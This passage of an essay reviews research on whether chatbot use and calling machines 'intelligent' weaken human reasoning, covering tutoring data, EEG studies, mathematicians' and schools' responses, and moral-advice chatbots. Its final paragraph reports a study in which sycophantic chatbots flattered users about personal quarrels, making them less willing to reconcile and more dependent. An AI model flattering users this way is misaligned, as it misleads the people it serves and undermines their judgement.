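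*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) offers similar evidence from a much larger dataset, some 3.2 million interactions with an online mathematics tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, students spent much less time on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot. Their habits did not change under supervision. When they later met such problems in supervised tests, they did worse than earlier students had. The researchers inferred AI use from these patterns rather than observing it, and their cleanest comparison uses only 6,698 answers. Still, a rival explanation such as the pandemic would have to explain why unsupervised work on these problems in particular sped up. Rismanchian, one of the researchers, expressed concern to FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

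*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study, but its evidence is weaker. The researchers had 54 people, mostly students from the Boston area, write short essays in three sessions over four months. A third used ChatGPT, a third a search engine and a third no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and still showed reduced connectivity. The researchers called this effect "cognitive debt".

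Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in their *Comment on* the experiment that it needed about 159 participants. They also object that lower connectivity might reflect attention or motivation, and that the paper doesn't make clear how the researchers corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests. The people with a search engine quoted their essays as well as those with no tools, which is odd if relying on tools builds up the debt. And perhaps the ChatGPT users felt less like authors because they had written less. That last objection seems right, and it makes the finding about ownership nearly trivial. It also leaves open whether someone who lets a machine write for years ends up worse at thinking.

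Surveys cannot settle that either. *PAUSE* (2026), a proposal for a tool to help people reflect on their AI use, summarises a study of 666 people in which Michael Gerlich (2025) found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, statistically accounted for the link, which was strongest among young people. But the link may also exist because people who dislike hard thinking use AI tools more.

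Other results show that the harm is avoidable. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho, 2024), an online experiment with 274 people, learners who got mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved more than those with no help, and about as much as those with hints from human tutors. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that disadvantaged students got better at managing their own learning with an AI mentor that could discuss strategy but not supply answers. But according to *The Impact of Unscaffolded GenAI Use on Pre-Service Teachers' AI Readiness*, trainee chemistry teachers who planned lessons with AI and no guidance did worse at the task than a control group, and critical thinking improved in neither group. Microsoft, which sells such tools, also concedes in its review *Learning outcomes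 with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that general-purpose chatbots without teaching safeguards can damage critical thinking.

These studies support the modest claim that people learn less from an exercise when they let a chatbot do it. That result does not depend on whether people call the chatbot intelligent. The studies also do not show that anyone's ability to reason has declined. Pupils who fail to learn something have not lost an ability they had, and none of the researchers tested the ability to judge which ends are worth pursuing, which critics of instrumental reason fear is being lost. To show that pupils understood less, the researchers had to count correct answers, a kind of measure that Friedrich distrusts.

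The way people talk may be changing too. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed transcripts of a very large number of academic talks on YouTube. They found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", abruptly became more common after its release. This is the closest there is to direct evidence that people copy machine patterns. However, some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had polished, and people can pick up words from a chatbot, as they always have from newspapers and television, without picking up a way of thinking.

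### The effects of calling them intelligent

In *Angstlust, Euphorie und Dystopia* (2026), the German critic Georg Seeßlen argues that AI can change how people think even if they neither use nor understand it. It does so, he says, through its presence as a promise, a rumour or a stock-market bet, and the change has only a loose connection with how the technology works. He adds that AI does not need human-like thought if people themselves think like machines. This is close to the degradation thesis, but Seeßlen supports it with cultural history and films, and offers no measurements.

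A few experiments address related questions. In a 2022 paper, *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Markus Langer and colleagues described the same decision-making systems to people under different names. The name affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them. The researchers did not test whether it also affected what people thought of human beings.

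Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin did study views of human beings in *The AI Effect* (2023), but they varied whether participants read about advances in AI, not whether machines were called intelligent. Participants who had read about these advances rated the attributes that distinguish humans from machines as more essential to being human than those who had not. This experimental evidence of the AI effect counts against the thesis. But it could still worry Friedrich. If people respond to clever machines by locating humanity in personality and feeling, they may be giving up reason as a defining human trait, which he wants to keep.

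In *AI-Induced Dehumanization* (2025), Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill report an effect in the direction the thesis predicts. People who met machines with social and emotional abilities credited them with a more humanlike mind, then judged actual people, such as employees, to be less human and were more willing to mistreat them. The effect disappeared when the machines had only high cognitive ability. This counts against a thesis about the word "intelligent", because it suggests that calling a chatbot a friend is more dangerous than calling it intelligent.

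Nobody appears to have changed only what a machine is called and then measured what people think reason is, or how well they reason. Researchers could test this by giving several thousand people the same chatbot for three months. They would introduce it to half as an intelligent assistant that reasons about their questions, and to the other half as a text generator that predicts words. Because people might use the chatbot more if it is called intelligent, some participants in each half would have to use it for a fixed time on fixed tasks, while the others used it as they liked. Comparing these groups would show how much of any effect comes directly from the name and how much comes from changes in use.

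Afterwards everyone would work without the chatbot. They might mark school essays together with recordings of the pupils explaining them, which would show how much weight they gave to explanation. They might also assess a plan that cheaply meets a foolish target. If the thesis is right, people who had the "intelligent" assistant should give less weight to the explanations and accept the foolish target more often. If the groups did not differ, a defender could still say that three months is too short, or that everyone had already heard these machines called intelligent for years. Both replies would be fair, but they would make the thesis very hard to test.

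### Mathematicians and their proxy

Institutions that reward machine-like output are easier to study, because they write their rules down. Mathematics is the clearest case in 2026, since AI systems now prove theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. On 11 September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's best-known prize, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians seek.

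Mathematicians themselves adopted proof as a proxy for understanding. This worked for a long time because someone who proved a hard theorem had almost always understood something new, so universities and prize committees could reward understanding by rewarding proofs. But the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's last two editions drew about 800 submissions. Its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November, even though the new rules limit each author to five.

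This supports the worry about narrowed standards better than any of the psychology experiments, although calling machines "intelligent" plays no visible part here. People whose careers depend on papers will produce them without understanding if a machine makes that possible.

But the mathematicians are also resisting, which one would not expect from the thesis. STOC lets authors and reviewers use AI but requires a video in which an author explains the work. According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), a group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and to test how well the candidate understands them. Like the teacher who asks follow-up questions, they are moving the reward from the text to the person's understanding of it. They do this without belittling the machines, since they conceded that AI outperforms them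 at much of what they used to count and concluded that they had been counting the wrong thing. This is very close to the rethinking Friedrich hopes for.

The new rules may not work, because an author can rehearse an explanation that a chatbot wrote, and viewers of a short video can't ask follow-up questions. Mathematicians are also unusually free to set their own standards, while an insurance clerk whose employer counts completed cases can't choose to be judged on a video instead.

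### Rules, lessons and moral advice

Schools have somewhat more freedom than the clerk. ED Medienspiegel, a Swiss press review, reports that the teachers' association advises shifting marking from the end product to the learning process, with regular intermediate steps and discussion. Since no reliable detector of AI text exists, the association also tells teachers to trust their gut when a pupil's style becomes suspiciously eloquent. This advice is much worse because it penalises pupils who have suddenly improved.

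Lenz wants teachers to give reasons instead of issuing bans. They would explain what a particular course should teach, what kind of activity an essay is meant to make possible, and whether AI helps or hinders that activity. He notes that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommends the same approach and has no single rule for all its courses. His proposal fits the Turkish experiment, where a change in design made a harmful chatbot harmless. Teachers can largely follow the proposal without deciding whether machines reason. A language teacher, for example, might allow a chatbot for conversation practice but forbid it for translation homework.

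The media philosopher Roberto Simanowski fears that people think less as they use AI more, yet he opposes keeping it out of schools. In *Fortschrittsfalle KI* (January 2026), he calls for a "philosophical" media literacy that covers what a medium does to its users as well as how to use it. He wants pupils to put every question twice, first asking the chatbot about a topic and then asking it, and themselves, why it answered as it did. They might ask why it suggests a cosmetics kit as a present for a girl and an experiment kit for a boy, or what changes if they ask how gun ownership relates to human rights instead of whether it is one. Such lessons would use AI to exercise the judgement that critics expect it to weaken. Simanowski cites no trial of them, and the evidence on unguided use suggests that much would depend on the teacher.

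Simanowski also applies the worry to politics. Members of the German initiative #ichbinhier, founded in 2016, contradict insults and falsehoods in hostile Facebook comment threads. Some researchers now propose having AI write such replies automatically. These replies might be just as well written, but Simanowski argues that the activists would stop experiencing themselves as engaged citizens, and that readers who suspected a bot would have no reason to listen. The case is similar to that of the school essay but stronger, because in a public argument it matters partly that a person cared enough to object.

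Markus Gabriel is far more hopeful. In an extract from his book *Ethische Intelligenz* in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (2026), he argues that we can and should build AI systems that improve us morally. He thinks ethics begins with learning to express one's feelings, since only then can people tell which impulses to follow and which to restrain. People reveal more through language than they notice, and chatbots find the patterns in it, so chatbots could show people things about themselves that they would otherwise miss. Gabriel compares philosophers' attempts to set limits that AI will never cross to desperate incantations, and he would presumably include Friedrich's. But he puts "know" in quotation marks when he writes that AI systems know us better than anyone, so his argument doesn't depend on machines understanding anything. *Ethical Intelligence*, a summary of his position from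 the festival phil.cologne, is less careful and refers to AI agents that "understand" our values.

Gabriel's proposal is worth considering because it directly answers the fear about instrumental reason. A person who sees her own motives more clearly is better placed to judge her ends. But existing chatbots tend to flatter. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), ran experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up, and they rated its answers more highly. Gabriel himself observes that chatbots constantly invite users to keep talking. A company that wanted to build his moral adviser would have to sell advice that users may like less than flattery, including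 advice to apologise.
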